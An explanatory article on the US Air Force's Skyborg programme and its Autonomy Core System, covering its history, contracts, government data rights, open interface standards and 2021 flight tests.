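# The Skyborg Autonomy Core System and its open, government-owned software architecture

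## What Skyborg was and why it needed its own autonomy software

Skyborg was a United States Air Force programme to develop software for uncrewed combat aircraft that would fly alongside crewed fighters. It began in October 2018 and wound down around 2023, when its work passed to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, through which the Air Force now intends to buy such aircraft. Skyborg's main product was the Autonomy Core System (ACS), the onboard software that flew and directed the aircraft. (Some official releases call it the "Autonomous Core System".) The Air Force wanted to own this software, run it on aircraft from different makers and let many suppliers add parts to it.

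### Cheap aircraft beside crewed fighters

The Air Force wanted such aircraft partly because crewed fighters are expensive. In March 2022 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, called the crewed fighters the service planned to buy "all too costly to fill out our needed force structure", according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force positions autonomous drones, networked weapon systems as top priorities*. An F-35A cost about $80 million. Kendall wanted uncrewed aircraft that cost at most half as much as the planned crewed fighters, and described a formation in which one fighter pilot would direct up to five uncrewed aircraft.

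The Air Force called aircraft of this kind "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose in combat but, unlike missiles, built for reuse. Military & Aerospace Electronics described the planned Skyborg aircraft as one that commanders could sacrifice to attack a high-value target, but that would return from routine missions and fly again. Low cost also changes tactics. Maj. Gen. Scott Jobe, then in charge of plans and requirements at Air Combat Command, argued in the U.S. Air Force's *Senior Leaders hold Background Briefing on Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2022) that uncrewed aircraft let a commander accept risks that would be hard to impose on a pilot. Gen. Kenneth Wilsbach, who commanded Pacific Air Forces, saw a use even for drones that get shot at, because the enemy uses up missiles on them.

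These arguments date from late in the programme's life. In March 2019 the programme manager, Ben Tran, gave a shorter version in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Skyborg program seeks industry input for artificial intelligence initiative*. He argued that low-cost aircraft would supply "mass" against a near-peer adversary and that autonomy would multiply their value.

Skyborg needed autonomy software because a fighter pilot cannot also fly five other aircraft by remote control. With existing drones, either a remote pilot flew the aircraft or an autopilot followed waypoints that a person had set, as Steve Trimble explained in Aviation Week's *Skyborg's Time Approaching, U.S. Air Force Says*. The MQ-9, a large armed drone, may detect a missile launcher that has just appeared, but a human pilot must decide whether to attack or avoid it. Autonomy here means that software on the aircraft does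 some of that observing and deciding. The fighter crew could then give an instruction instead of working the controls, and the aircraft could still make some decisions if an enemy cut the radio link.

### Programme, software and aircraft

Officials and reporters used the name Skyborg for a programme, its software and an aircraft, often without distinguishing them. The programme consisted of offices, contracts and budgets, and the software was the Autonomy Core System (ACS). The aircraft were drones that manufacturers supplied for experiments. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Autonomous Aircraft Experiment (AAx)* names three of them: the Kratos XQ-58 Valkyrie, the smaller Kratos UTAP-22 Mako and the General Atomics MQ-20 Avenger. The sleek grey drone pictured in most articles about Skyborg is the laboratory's concept art.

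Skyborg's emphasis shifted away from building a new aircraft over time. In March 2019 the Air Force Research Laboratory announced that it was working towards a prototype "Autonomous, Unmanned Combat Air Vehicle". By August 2021, Breaking Defense's *Budgetary Pressures Could Push Skyborg Beyond 2023* (2021) described three linked efforts: a low-cost drone, the ACS, and a campaign of flight experiments. The laboratory's public fact sheet, *What Is Skyborg?* (2021), defined the whole as "an autonomous aircraft teaming architecture". A year later DefenseScoop reported that the programme was not focused on a new drone.

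Accounts of Skyborg's progress can mislead readers because they include events that did not test the Autonomy Core System (ACS). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The 'Vanguard' of Change* (2020) counted among the programme's "snags" a July 2020 accident in which a fault in the rocket-assisted take-off system caused a Valkyrie to leave its launcher during pre-flight checks. The magazine's later article, *'Wildly Successful' Skyborg Will Become Program of Record*, listed among its achievements a December 2020 flight in which a Valkyrie carried equipment that let an F-22 and an F-35 exchange data. The ACS did not fly until 29 April 2021, as Breaking Defense reported.

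Trimble wrote that the software on the first two Skyborg flights of 2021 was ODIN, an acronym the Air Force declined to define. Breaking Defense called the software on the same flights the ACS. It is unclear from these accounts whether ODIN was another name for the ACS or for some part of it.

### Why the software was to outlast the aircraft

Skyborg needed its own autonomy software partly because its aircraft were meant to be attritable. If the Air Force expects to lose aircraft, it has good reason to keep what it learns in something that outlasts any one of them. Edwards Air Force Base's *Air Force announces Vanguard PEOs* (2020), a caption from that February, gave the aim as "a transferable autonomy foundation for a family of layered, unmanned air vehicles".

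Each aircraft flies with heavily customised software, Trimble noted, so a new type usually needs new code. Skyborg aimed instead for a software suite that the government owned and could load into the mission computer of any uncrewed aircraft. At the 2022 briefing, Jobe said basic flight controls should be separate from the mission systems, so that engineers can add a new skill, much as one adds an app to a phone, without retesting all the flight controls. Brig. Gen. Dale White, the acquisition officer who co-led Skyborg, described the airframe's purpose as carrying the software and mission systems into combat, though its design would still depend on range, survivability and payload.

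Software can also improve after delivery. Matt Duquette, an engineer at the laboratory, called Skyborg "a vessel for AI technologies" in 2019, meaning that it could start with simple algorithms for controlling an aircraft in airspace and later take on more complicated ones for parts of a mission. The Air Force's request to industry that month likewise called for first fielding a system that met an immediate need, then using it to develop more complex AI.

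Caitlin Lee of the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, praised Skyborg's rapid testing but doubted that autonomy software could be separated so cleanly from the aircraft. She told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI must be "constantly integrated and developed within a platform and optimized for that platform". If Lee is right, each new aircraft needs its own integration work, and the benefit of portability depends on how much of that work the common software saves.

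### The two organisations in charge

Skyborg began in an office for development planning and experimentation at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the service's main scientific organisation. The Air Force then made it one of its first three Vanguard programmes. These were priority efforts that paired the laboratory with an acquisition team from the start, in the hope of avoiding the "valley of death", where working technology fails to become something the military buys. AFRL's web page *Skyborg* dates the designation to 2019. One Air & Space Forces Magazine report gives September 2020, which cannot be right, because an official release in July 2020 already described Skyborg as a Vanguard chosen in late 2019.

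AFRL supplied the technology for Skyborg, and the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center (AFLCMC), which buys and supports the service's equipment, handled the contracts. Brig. Gen. Heather Pringle, commander of the laboratory, led Skyborg jointly with White, whose office at AFLCMC handled fighters and advanced aircraft. The laboratory placed some of its staff in that office and others at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where they worked on flying the algorithms on several types of aircraft. White told reporters in August 2022, "I get to steer what I think she should be looking at." As White described it, Pringle's laboratory then did the work, and the results informed what the Air Force would buy.

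### From a request for information to prototypes

Skyborg became public on 15 March 2019, when Will Roper, the Air Force's acquisition chief, announced the initiative and the laboratory asked companies what they already had that might suit it. They had until 15 April to reply. According to Avionics, Roper spoke of a "quarterback in the sky" that would train with pilots and later work with attritable aircraft. The laboratory had not chosen an aircraft; Tran stressed modularity and an open systems architecture instead. A separate solicitation later that year was for a "design agent" to put the software together, a role that went to the contractor Leidos.

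AFLCMC next turned to aircraft, awarding contracts to Boeing, General Atomics, Kratos and Northrop Grumman in July 2020, as Mayer announced in *AFLCMC awards Skyborg contract*. These were indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contracts, which settle terms in advance and make a company eligible to compete for later orders. The often-repeated figure of $400 million was the ceiling on all such orders combined, not the amount the Air Force spent or any company received.

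The pool then grew. A second round, which the Air Force Research Laboratory also publicised, added nine members:

- AeroVironment
- Autodyne
- BAE System Controls
- Blue Force Technologies
- Fregata Systems
- Lockheed Martin
- NextGen Aeronautics
- Sierra Technical Services
- Wichita State University

White said the mix of established and "non-traditional" contractors was deliberate. Volansi, a maker of delivery drones, became the fourteenth member of the pool. Inside Defense reported that the pool's members could compete for orders through 2026.

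White had told reporters on 28 July 2020 that the Air Force would probably pick its prototype makers in 60 to 90 days, as Host reported in *US Air Force reveals Skyborg acquisition strategy*, but it took until December. Kratos received $37.8 million, Boeing $25.7 million and General Atomics $14.3 million, each for 24 months, according to Mayer's *AFLCMC awards contract for Skyborg prototypes*. The awards totaled about $78 million, less than a fifth of the ceiling. Northrop Grumman, one of the original four, received none of them. The Air Force expected the first aircraft by May 2021 and experiments from that July. It would use the aircraft to test the ACS and to show potential users what attritable aircraft could do.

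Skyborg was a small programme by the standards of combat aviation. The Air Force requested $40.9 million for it in fiscal 2021 and $58.6 million in fiscal 2022, and planned to focus the second year's work on the ACS.

### The 2023 goal and the end of the programme

Skyborg had two separate targets for 2023, which reports sometimes confused. In 2019, Tran stated the original target of an "early operational capability" by the end of calendar year 2023, meaning a prototype in the field that operational units could begin to use. The other target was to make Skyborg a programme of record, a formal procurement programme with its own place in the budget, in fiscal 2023.

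In August 2021, the Air Force was no longer committed to the early capability, and White would no longer commit to a date for a programme of record, Trimble reported in *U.S. Air Force Looks Beyond 2023 For Skyborg Fielding*. The main reason White gave was that Skyborg had to compete for money with everything else in the portfolio. White also wanted more work on "both the platform and the autonomy piece" before any transition. In a statement on 16 August, White promised that the team would "be ready in 2023" but did not promise funding.

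The Air Force missed the first target. As late as August 2024, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2024) quoted the service's plan to field an operational capability "before the end of the decade", with a production decision in fiscal 2026. The Air Force came closer to the second target, though under other program names. A budget line called Autonomous Collaborative Platforms took over Skyborg's work in fiscal 2023. For fiscal 2024, the Air Force requested nearly $119 million for that line and $522 million for CCA as a whole, according to Defense Daily.

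It is harder to say exactly when Skyborg ended. White said in August 2022 that it was "still flying" and had flown that June. In November, Kristen Baldwin, the Air Force's deputy assistant secretary for science, technology and engineering, said the service was "closing down" the Vanguard and would move its technology into CCA in 2023 after a last software demonstration. DefenseScoop's *AFRL's Skyborg program gearing up for final software demonstration* reported her remarks at length. According to the laboratory's current web page, Skyborg "successfully concluded" and passed to CCA. The page gives no end date and does not mention the final demonstration, and the latest flight it describes took place in October 2021.

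Two sources from 2023 narrow the range slightly. After an XQ-58A flew with different AI software on 25 July, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* credited a partnership that "began with the Skyborg Vanguard", which treats Skyborg as a starting point for newer work. The laboratory's *Skyborg* (2023) fact sheet still used the present tense, but it repeats the 2021 text almost word for word under the same release number, so its tense is poor evidence that the programme was still running. Most likely, Skyborg gradually gave way to newer work during 2023.

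White had promised in November 2022 that the ACS would be a "direct lift" into CCA, but the aircraft makers had no such assurance. In April 2024 the Air Force chose two companies to build production-representative CCA aircraft. General Atomics was the only one of the three Skyborg prototype winners chosen, and the other company, Anduril, had not been in Skyborg's pool. Boeing had been one of five companies with earlier CCA design contracts, but Kratos had not. The aircraft did prove replaceable. The software's fate is harder to summarize, because CCA now relies on autonomy suppliers who build to a government-owned interface standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA).

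### What the public can read

Most public information about Skyborg comes from the people who ran it, through press releases, two editions of a fact sheet, contract notices and remarks to reporters. Trade journalists added dates, names and some scepticism about the schedule, but they too relied largely on briefings by White and other officials. White, who called the programme "wildly successful", was one of its two leaders. Many of the releases also describe plans, without showing whether Skyborg later carried them out.

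Most of the technical documents are missing from the public record. Inside Defense reported that when the programme office sought its design agent, it marked the statement of objectives, which set out what the contractor was to achieve, "for official use only", keeping it from general release. The office also warned in its notice that contractors might have to work at the top-secret level. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that some flight tests went unannounced, so even a complete list of published flights would omit some of the ACS's flying.

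## What "open", "modular" and "government-owned" meant

The Air Force wanted the ACS to be open, modular and government-owned. Software can have any one of these properties without the other two.

Software has an open architecture when its developer documents the interfaces well enough for outside suppliers to build to them. Interfaces are the points where the software exchanges data with other software or equipment. Software is modular when engineers can replace one part without rewriting the rest. It is government-owned when the government holds the copyright and decides who else may use the code.

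A company could write autonomy software in separable parts but keep secret how they connect, so that nobody else could supply a replacement part. That software would be modular but closed. If the company instead published the commands that a program accepts but didn't divide the program into separable parts, the software would be open but not modular. The government could own either program, or neither.

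Open architecture also differs from open-source code, which anyone may read, change and pass on. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Open Mission Systems (OMS) in a Nutshell* describes OMS as a government-owned specification for connecting software and equipment in weapon systems. A company that follows it must disclose its product's external interfaces and the computing resources the product needs, but need not disclose the product's inner workings. An open system can therefore contain closed parts, and the Department of the Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) lists a "black-box" component inside an open government architecture as one option.

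### What the Air Force asked industry for

The Air Force asked for openness and modularity first. In March 2019 its researchers told companies that Skyborg needed an open software architecture, with toolkits for changing complex behaviours quickly, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Air Force eyes inexpensive Skyborg unmanned combat aircraft* (2019). They wanted components that followed open-systems standards and worked easily with other companies' products. They wanted to avoid the risks of obsolete technology, technology unique to one vendor, and reliance on a single source of supply and maintenance. Together these risks amount to vendor lock, in which a buyer cannot leave a supplier because nobody else can change or replace its product.

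When the programme office sought a system design agent later that year, Inside Defense reported that it wanted a modular, open architecture in which the government had unlimited data rights. The agent would do engineering and programming. It would also hire and manage subcontractors, which it could do faster than the government. The office asked for low technical barriers to entry, a way to add new technology quickly and contributions from a variety of companies. It also wanted the design to encourage companies to treat rapid innovation and repeated design improvements as a main source of profit.

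The office barred the agent from follow-on prime contracts for Skyborg, but the agent could still work under them as a subcontractor. The likely reason was to avoid a conflict of interest, because a company that designs an interface can shape it to suit its own products. The restriction removed much of the reward for doing so.

The Air Force had set aside $7.5 million for fiscal 2020 and expected to choose an agent in March. It chose Leidos on 19 May 2020, and Breaking Defense put the award at about $28 million. Trimble reported in *AFRL Taps Leidos To Adapt Sea Hunter Autonomy For Skyborg* that the company would adapt the autonomy software of Sea Hunter, an experimental uncrewed ship. Some of the code therefore probably existed before Skyborg paid for any, which complicates the claim that the government owned the ACS.

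### Owning software and having the right to use it

American defence contractors usually own the software they write, even when the government pays for it. According to *DoD Releases Intellectual Property Guidebook*, a summary of Pentagon guidance by the law firm PilieroMazza, the government rarely takes ownership of intellectual property created under its contracts. It instead receives a licence, known as data rights, and even "unlimited rights" are a form of licence.

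The Pentagon's standard contract clause for non-commercial software, Code of Federal Regulations' *48 CFR 252.227–7014* (2020), sets out three main grades of government rights to the software. Which grade applies depends on who paid for the development.

| Grade | Who paid | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | The government alone | Use, change and share the software for any purpose, and let others do the same |
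| Government purpose rights | The government and the company | Use it freely within government, and share it outside for government work but not for commercial use; the rights become unlimited after five years unless the parties agree otherwise |
| Restricted rights | The company alone | Run it on one computer at a time, make a few copies, and share it only in limited cases such as repairs |

The two sides can also negotiate a special licence. The company keeps every right it does not grant. The August 2025 version of the clause, *Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* (2025), keeps the same three grades.

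Restricted rights would have defeated Skyborg's purpose, because the Air Force could not have copied the software freely across a fleet or asked a rival company to improve it. Government purpose rights would have met most of the programme's needs. They let the government give code to competing contractors, who cannot sell it commercially, and transfer it to foreign governments. The programme office asked for unlimited rights, which gave more freedom than it needed just to change suppliers.

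W. Jay DeVecchio, a procurement lawyer, pointed out in The Government Contractor's *Here Is How You Actually Negotiate IP Rights In Other Transactions* (2020) that the standard clauses do not oblige a company to deliver anything. Unless the contract separately requires source code, the government may have full rights to change a program but not the files it needs to do so. The licence is also non-exclusive, so the company can keep selling the same software elsewhere.

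The Air Force planned to use a prototype "other transaction", a type of agreement that falls outside most procurement law, so none of these grades applied automatically. Under the Department of Defense's *OT Guide* (2018), then in force, the usual statutes on patents and technical data did not apply, and intellectual property rights were "fully negotiable". DeVecchio found that agencies often borrowed the standard clauses anyway and altered them, so a familiar term could have a different meaning. If the Air Force kept to its plan, "unlimited data rights" meant whatever its agreement with Leidos defined them to mean. Breaking Defense called the award a contract without specifying the type, and the terms are not public.

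### Did the government's rights cover older code?

The public evidence does not show whether unlimited rights covered code that existed before the award. Inside Defense's account of the 2019 notice mentions the rights but not that code.

The ACS probably included such code. The Air Force expected to draw on several sources besides the Sea Hunter software. On 15 May 2020, four days before the Leidos award, it described the future Skyborg core as a "best-of-breed combination of industry and government solutions", according to Intelligence Community News' *AFRL issues SPEAD call for proposals*. The Air Force Research Laboratory (2021) later wrote that Skyborg built on research and development from across the Department of Defense.

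If earlier government contracts had paid for all of the Sea Hunter autonomy, the government could already have held unlimited rights in it. If Leidos had paid for some modules itself, the standard clause would have given the government only restricted rights in those modules unless the company agreed to grant more. The clause calls for deciding who paid "at the lowest practicable level", so one software suite can contain modules under all three grades of rights.

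Leidos may well have granted broader rights, since the programme office had asked for them from the start. But under the Pentagon's guidance, negotiators were also supposed to weigh what each side had already invested. At worst, the Air Force would have had full rights to the new code surrounding an older core that only Leidos could change, which would have meant vendor lock inside a system that officials described as government-owned. The Air Force sought unlimited rights, but it is not publicly known whether it obtained them for the whole ACS.

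### How a common interface works

Legal rights determine who may change software, while interfaces do much to determine how hard the change is. Suppose the Air Force wants to replace the module that plans an aircraft's route with a better one from another company. With a common interface, the work might go as follows:

1. The Air Force defines two messages, a route request and a reply. The request contains the aircraft's position, its destination, the areas to avoid and the remaining fuel. The reply contains a list of waypoints with heights and speeds. The definition also fixes the units, the data format and the message that means "no route exists".
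2. The new supplier writes a planner that accepts the request and returns the reply. It can use any method it likes and keep that method secret.
3. Engineers send the planner sample requests on a test bench and check that the replies have the right form and arrive in time.
4. They install the new planner in place of the old one. The software that requests routes and the software that flies them do not change, because both still exchange the same messages.
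5. They test the whole system again. A correctly formatted route may still contain a turn too tight for that aircraft.

The laboratory's OMS guide describes a similar case, in which engineers add target-recognition software to a weapon system that already follows the standard. They recompile the new software with a supplied layer of code that connects it to the system. The software then uses standard formats to receive sensor data and report the objects it has identified. The engineers also need to adjust the operators' display and the software that monitors the system's health, but not the sensors or the vehicle management system.

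A shared interface saves more work as the number of products grows. If 3 autonomy packages must run on 4 types of aircraft and every pairing needs its own connection, engineers have to build 3 × 4 = 12 integrations. With one shared interface, they adapt each package and each aircraft once, for a total of 3 + 4 = 7 adaptations. Adding a fourth package would then take one more adaptation instead of four more integrations.

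The benefit disappears when there are few products. Two packages on two aircraft need four pieces of work either way, and a single package on four aircraft needs five adaptations instead of four integrations. The arithmetic also leaves out testing, since each of the 12 combinations of package and aircraft may still behave differently.

The laboratory states in its guide that OMS offers only "Plug and Talk" and does not guarantee "plug and play". Components can exchange data, but programmes still need systems engineering to use them. A programme can also apply OMS to only some of its components, so the label alone does not show how much of a system outsiders can replace.

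### Which standard did the ACS use?

OMS and the Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI) were the two obvious candidates for Skyborg. UCI is a set of messages through which machines exchange mission-level commands and information. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Open Mission Systems/Universal Command and Control Interface* treats the two as related but distinct. OMS covers how software services and equipment connect, and it has technical and documentation requirements beyond the use of UCI messages, so a system can use UCI without complying with OMS.

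The Air Force's main public descriptions of Skyborg do not establish that the ACS used either. In July 2020 Mayer wrote that the programme would combine attritable aircraft with "open missions systems". The phrase may be a slip for the standard's name, but it may equally be a general description. The laboratory's 2021 fact sheet promised an "open approach" but named no interface standard.

Later evidence is suggestive at best. *Mission Systems ASE Architecture Review Board* (Liu and Noble, 2026) lists the MQ-20 Avenger, one of Skyborg's test aircraft, among the platforms adopting UCI, but this does not show which messages the ACS exchanged on that aircraft years earlier.

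Liu and Noble, who work on these standards for the Air Force, also wrote that programmes adopting UCI write their own extensions, so two systems that both use UCI may need a translator between them. The Air Force is developing a new version with a common core of messages to reduce the need for translation. Even if the ACS did use UCI, an outside supplier would have needed to know which version and which extensions it used.

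### From a government-owned core to a government-owned interface

In the CCA programme, by contrast, the government owns only the interface standard, A-GRA, and companies compete to supply the software that uses it. Liu and Noble describe A-GRA as a "platform agnostic messaging standard", meaning a common set of messages that does not depend on the type of aircraft.

Under A-GRA, the aircraft maker provides "flight autonomy", which performs the primary flight functions, and another company can provide "mission autonomy", which handles tactics and the wider mission. Both build to the same interface. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the standard's official page, calls this strategy "Mission Autonomy Sold Separately".

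Shield AI and RTX's Collins Aerospace are the two publicly named suppliers of mission autonomy for CCA. In February 2026, Col. Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter portfolio, said the work with them showed that the service was "not locked into a single solution or a single vendor", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*.

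The Air Force published A-GRA on 28 July 2026, together with the Agile Mission Suite Government Reference Architecture, a sister standard for sensors and other mission equipment. *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* (Smith, 2026) reported that the sister standard absorbs OMS. CCA suppliers had already been building to A-GRA for months, but publication gave companies outside the programme access too. This is a practical test of openness that the ACS has not publicly met.

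In its announcement, *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*, the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center presented the standards as a way to break vendor lock. Like Jobe in 2022, it argued for keeping mission software separate from safety-critical systems so that updates would not affect airworthiness, the aircraft's approval as safe to fly.

The phrase "Government reference architecture" goes back to Skyborg. In July 2020 Pringle promised that the programme would provide a "foundational Government reference architecture" for a family of autonomous aircraft, a description that A-GRA fits closely.

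Using government reference architectures had also become general Air Force policy by the time A-GRA appeared. In October 2024 the Department of the Air Force (2024) said it had worked for more than 20 years on dozens of open standards, developed by groups that had little contact with one another. It said it would use government reference architectures to bring such standards together. A-GRA could owe its name and form to that wider policy as much as to Skyborg.

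Neither the July 2026 announcement nor A-GRA's official page mentions Skyborg or the ACS. The idea clearly continued, and some of the interface work may have too, but there is no public evidence that A-GRA or the companies' software contains ACS code. White's promise of a "direct lift" into CCA was a statement of intent. The Air Force could in principle have adapted the ACS to A-GRA and offered it beside the commercial packages, but it has not announced doing so.

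### The case for each model

A government-owned core lets the Air Force hire any qualified company to fix or extend the software, provided the Air Force has both the code and broad rights to it. The work can then continue if the original supplier fails or loses interest. Small companies can also contribute a single module without building a whole autonomy system.

The government must then act as a software developer, or pay a design agent to act as one, for as long as the aircraft fly. The agent may become hard to replace because its engineers know the code best, even if the licence allows others to work on it. A flaw in a shared core can also affect every aircraft that uses it.

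The demand for unlimited rights may keep out companies with valuable software of their own, and so make it harder for a programme to get the best commercial algorithms. DeVecchio, writing from the contractors' perspective, advised them that giving up rights in privately funded work was "just stupid".

The government avoids much of that conflict by owning only the interface. Companies keep their code, so they have more reason to invest their own money in it. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Autonomy Stack*, an industry representative argued that A-GRA lets a company develop one autonomy core for many aircraft instead of starting again for each programme. The Air Force can compare rival packages on the same aircraft and replace one that performs poorly.

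The evidence that replacement is quick comes mostly from the model's supporters. Open Arsenal advertises moving autonomy software between aircraft "in hours rather than months". Col. John Dayton, then responsible for the Air Force's mission systems architectures, said the time needed to swap a human-machine interface, the controls and displays a person uses, had fallen from four months to under five hours (quoted in Taylor, 2025, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*). That improvement came in a laboratory and did not involve the software that directs the aircraft.

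The interface model can also move vendor lock from the aircraft to the autonomy package. If the Air Force wants to change the internals of a company's software but lacks the rights or the source code, it must ask that company or replace the whole package. A replacement may connect within hours, but crews would have to learn how it behaves and testers would have to examine its decisions anew. The July 2026 announcement does not specify what rights the government has in the competing companies' code.

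The standard also needs upkeep. The Air Force has to revise the interface as missions change, update the test tools to match, and stop suppliers from adding private extensions, as happened with UCI. Maintaining only the standard is probably less work than maintaining an entire autonomy system, but it gives the government less control over how the aircraft behave.

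## Running the same software on different aircraft

Autonomy software is portable if it can run on different aircraft with little change. Engineers usually achieve this by dividing the control of the aircraft into two layers. The autonomy software issues general commands, such as a heading, an altitude or a waypoint. A second layer, written for one type of aircraft, turns each command into engine settings and movements of the control surfaces, and keeps the aircraft within its limits. To move the autonomy software to a new aircraft, engineers connect it to that aircraft's layer.

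This is the general principle, but the Air Force has not published a design that shows how far the ACS followed it. One documented example of the principle is the X-62A, a modified F-16 on which the Air Force tests autonomy software. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flying a safety program called Guardrails on that aircraft. Guardrails calculates how hard the aircraft should pull and how fast it should roll. A Lockheed Martin module, the System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS), converts those figures into commands for the actuators that move the control surfaces.

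Pringle gave the closest public description of the ACS's aircraft-specific part in September 2022, in DefenseScoop's *X-62 aircraft is 'booked solid' as a flying testbed for autonomy technology*. Pringle said a common core would "aviate, navigate, communicate", and "apps" developed for each type of aircraft would plug into it. The laboratory was still working on the apps, and Pringle did not explain whether they would translate commands, add skills such as fighter tactics, or do both.

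A common core needs accurate data about each aircraft. The radius of a level turn is v²/(g tan φ), where v is the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and φ the angle of bank. At a 30-degree bank, an aircraft flying at 150 metres per second turns with a radius of about 4 kilometres, while one flying at 220 metres per second turns with a radius of about 8.5 kilometres. If both are heading straight for a geo-fence, a boundary set in software that the aircraft must not cross, the faster one must begin its turn more than twice as far away to obey the same command to stay inside.

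### The flights of 2021

The Air Force has published details of ACS flights on three dates.

| Date in 2021 | Aircraft | Duration | Reported behaviours | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April | One Kratos UTAP-22 Mako | 2 hours 10 minutes | Basic flying, navigation commands, geo-fences, flight limits, "coordinated maneuvering" | Airborne and ground stations |
| 24 June | One General Atomics MQ-20 Avenger | 2 hours 30 minutes | The same | Ground station |
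| 26 October | Two MQ-20s | "Multi-hour" | Coordinated flight by two aircraft, navigation commands, geo-fences, flight limits | Ground station |

The April flight, from Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida, tested whether the ACS could fly safely. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the ACS followed navigation commands, reacted to geo-fences and stayed within the flight envelope, the range of speeds, heights and manoeuvres in which an aircraft can fly safely. White called the software an "early version" of Skyborg's brain. Scott reported in *Skyborg ACS starts AAAx flight testing* that the Mako made three test flights between 29 April and 5 May, though the Air Force described only the first.

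In June the ACS flew the MQ-20 at Edwards Air Force Base in California during Orange Flag, a large test exercise. A safety pilot first brought the aircraft to steady, level flight at altitude, and an operator then handed control to the ACS, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Skyborg Successfully Integrates into Orange Flag Large Force Test Event*. The Air Force did not report that the ACS handled takeoff or landing for either type of aircraft.

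The term "coordinated maneuvering" is unclear here because only one aircraft carried the ACS. Pilots call a turn coordinated when the aircraft does not slip sideways. The Air Force may have meant that, or it may have meant coordination with another aircraft, real or simulated.

In the October flight, two MQ-20s flew autonomously and communicated with each other to coordinate, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Skyborg Demonstrates Unmanned-Unmanned Autonomous Teaming at Orange Flag*. The base did not describe the manoeuvres, the distance between the aircraft or the messages they exchanged.

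### What the second aircraft proved

The Air Force Research Laboratory wrote that the June flight had proved the ACS's "modularity, portability, and scalability" because the same software release had shown the same capabilities on "a completely different aircraft".

The flight does support portability for basic flying, since the two aircraft were different types from different manufacturers. The Mako derives from a target drone, as Scott noted, while the Avenger belongs to the Pentagon's largest class of uncrewed aircraft. Breaking Defense's *Skyborg AI Flies Second Drone; Demos 'Portability'* places the Mako one class below. Both are fixed-wing jets, however, so the result provides little evidence about portability to aircraft that fly very differently, such as helicopters.

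In June, engineers changed the aircraft and kept the software, which did not demonstrate modularity. To do that, they would have had to replace one part of the software and show that the rest still worked. The laboratory did not define "scalability", which could refer to larger aircraft, more aircraft or more complicated missions. The June flight showed only that the ACS could fly a larger aircraft, and the October flight extended the evidence to a pair of aircraft.

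None of the three announcements mentions the ACS using sensors to find a target or controlling a weapon. Scott saw "what appears to be a sensor package" on the Mako, but that isn't evidence that the ACS used it.

The announcements also omit how much integration work was done. "The same software release" may have included settings for each aircraft, and the manufacturers may have written connecting code outside it. The MQ-20 flight came seven weeks after the last reported Mako flight, but General Atomics had held its prototype contract since December 2020 and could have started preparing long before. Without a record of the work done for each aircraft, the flights cannot resolve Lee's doubt about how much a common core saves.

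In August 2021, the Air Force disclosed that it had recently awarded options worth up to $13.2 million to Kratos for the XQ-58A Valkyrie and up to $7 million to General Atomics for the MQ-20, according to Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Skyborg Vanguard takes next steps toward Program of Record*. The options, worth up to $20.2 million combined, covered further integration of the ACS and flight experiments through fiscal 2022. The announcement did not price the two separately, so the cost of integration alone cannot be determined from it. General Atomics was to continue integrating the ACS on the MQ-20 even though the aircraft had already flown with it in June, which suggests that integration was still incomplete after that flight.

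The Air Force did not publish failure data for these flights, such as how often a safety pilot took back control or the ACS missed a command. The Air Force Research Laboratory later wrote that the experiments had helped it "discover capability gaps in autonomous systems", but it did not list the gaps.

### Later flights on the same aircraft

The ACS flew more often than the three announcements suggest. By August 2022 the Air Force Research Laboratory's team had carried out 16 "live test events" to evaluate it on the Valkyrie, Mako and Avenger, according to the laboratory's *Modified NF-16 helps accelerate tactical autonomy development*. Public accounts cover at most five of these events, counting each known flight separately. The laboratory counted from March 2021, before the first ACS flight, so some events may not have involved the ACS flying an aircraft.

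The Valkyrie was probably the third type to fly with the ACS. Aviation & Defence Universe's *Kratos, USAF Complete Successful XQ-58A Valkyrie Skyborg Flight Series* (2022) reported Kratos's July 2022 announcement of a series of Skyborg flights by two production Valkyries. The fuller text in Defence Industry Europe's *Kratos and USAF completed successful XQ-58A Valkyrie Skyborg flight series* does not mention the ACS, the length of the flights or what the aircraft did. The Air Force Research Laboratory's count links the ACS to the Valkyrie, but its separate fact sheet, *Autonomous Aircraft Experiment* (2022), describes experiments with "various autonomy technologies" on the same three aircraft, so a Valkyrie flight in the Skyborg programme did not necessarily use the ACS.

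The laboratory's list omits a planned fourth type, Boeing's Airpower Teaming System, a drone developed with Australia. White had said that it would fly with the ACS in 2022, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Contracts Advance Skyborg Toward Becoming Program of Record on Time*, but no public account shows that it did.

### The X-62A and other autonomy software

The Air Force upgraded the X-62A partly for Skyborg, so the aircraft is easy to mistake for another ACS aircraft. Casem (2021) wrote in *NF-16D VISTA becomes X-62A* that SACS was meant to support the programme's autonomy testing. A year later, Scott reported in *X-62 set to fly in support of Skyborg autonomy development* that there were plans to begin those flights by the end of 2022. Matthew Niemiec, who led the laboratory's autonomous aircraft experiments, said more cautiously that the X-62A "could host" behaviours from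 the ACS and from other suppliers.

The Air Force had a practical reason to use the X-62A, since its pilot can switch off the autonomy software and Niemiec expected the aircraft to increase the pace of testing tenfold. He said data from the earlier drone tests had shown the need for a mature aircraft of this kind. His remark is the closest the programme came to publishing a shortcoming of its first campaign, and it concerned the pace of testing more than the ACS itself.

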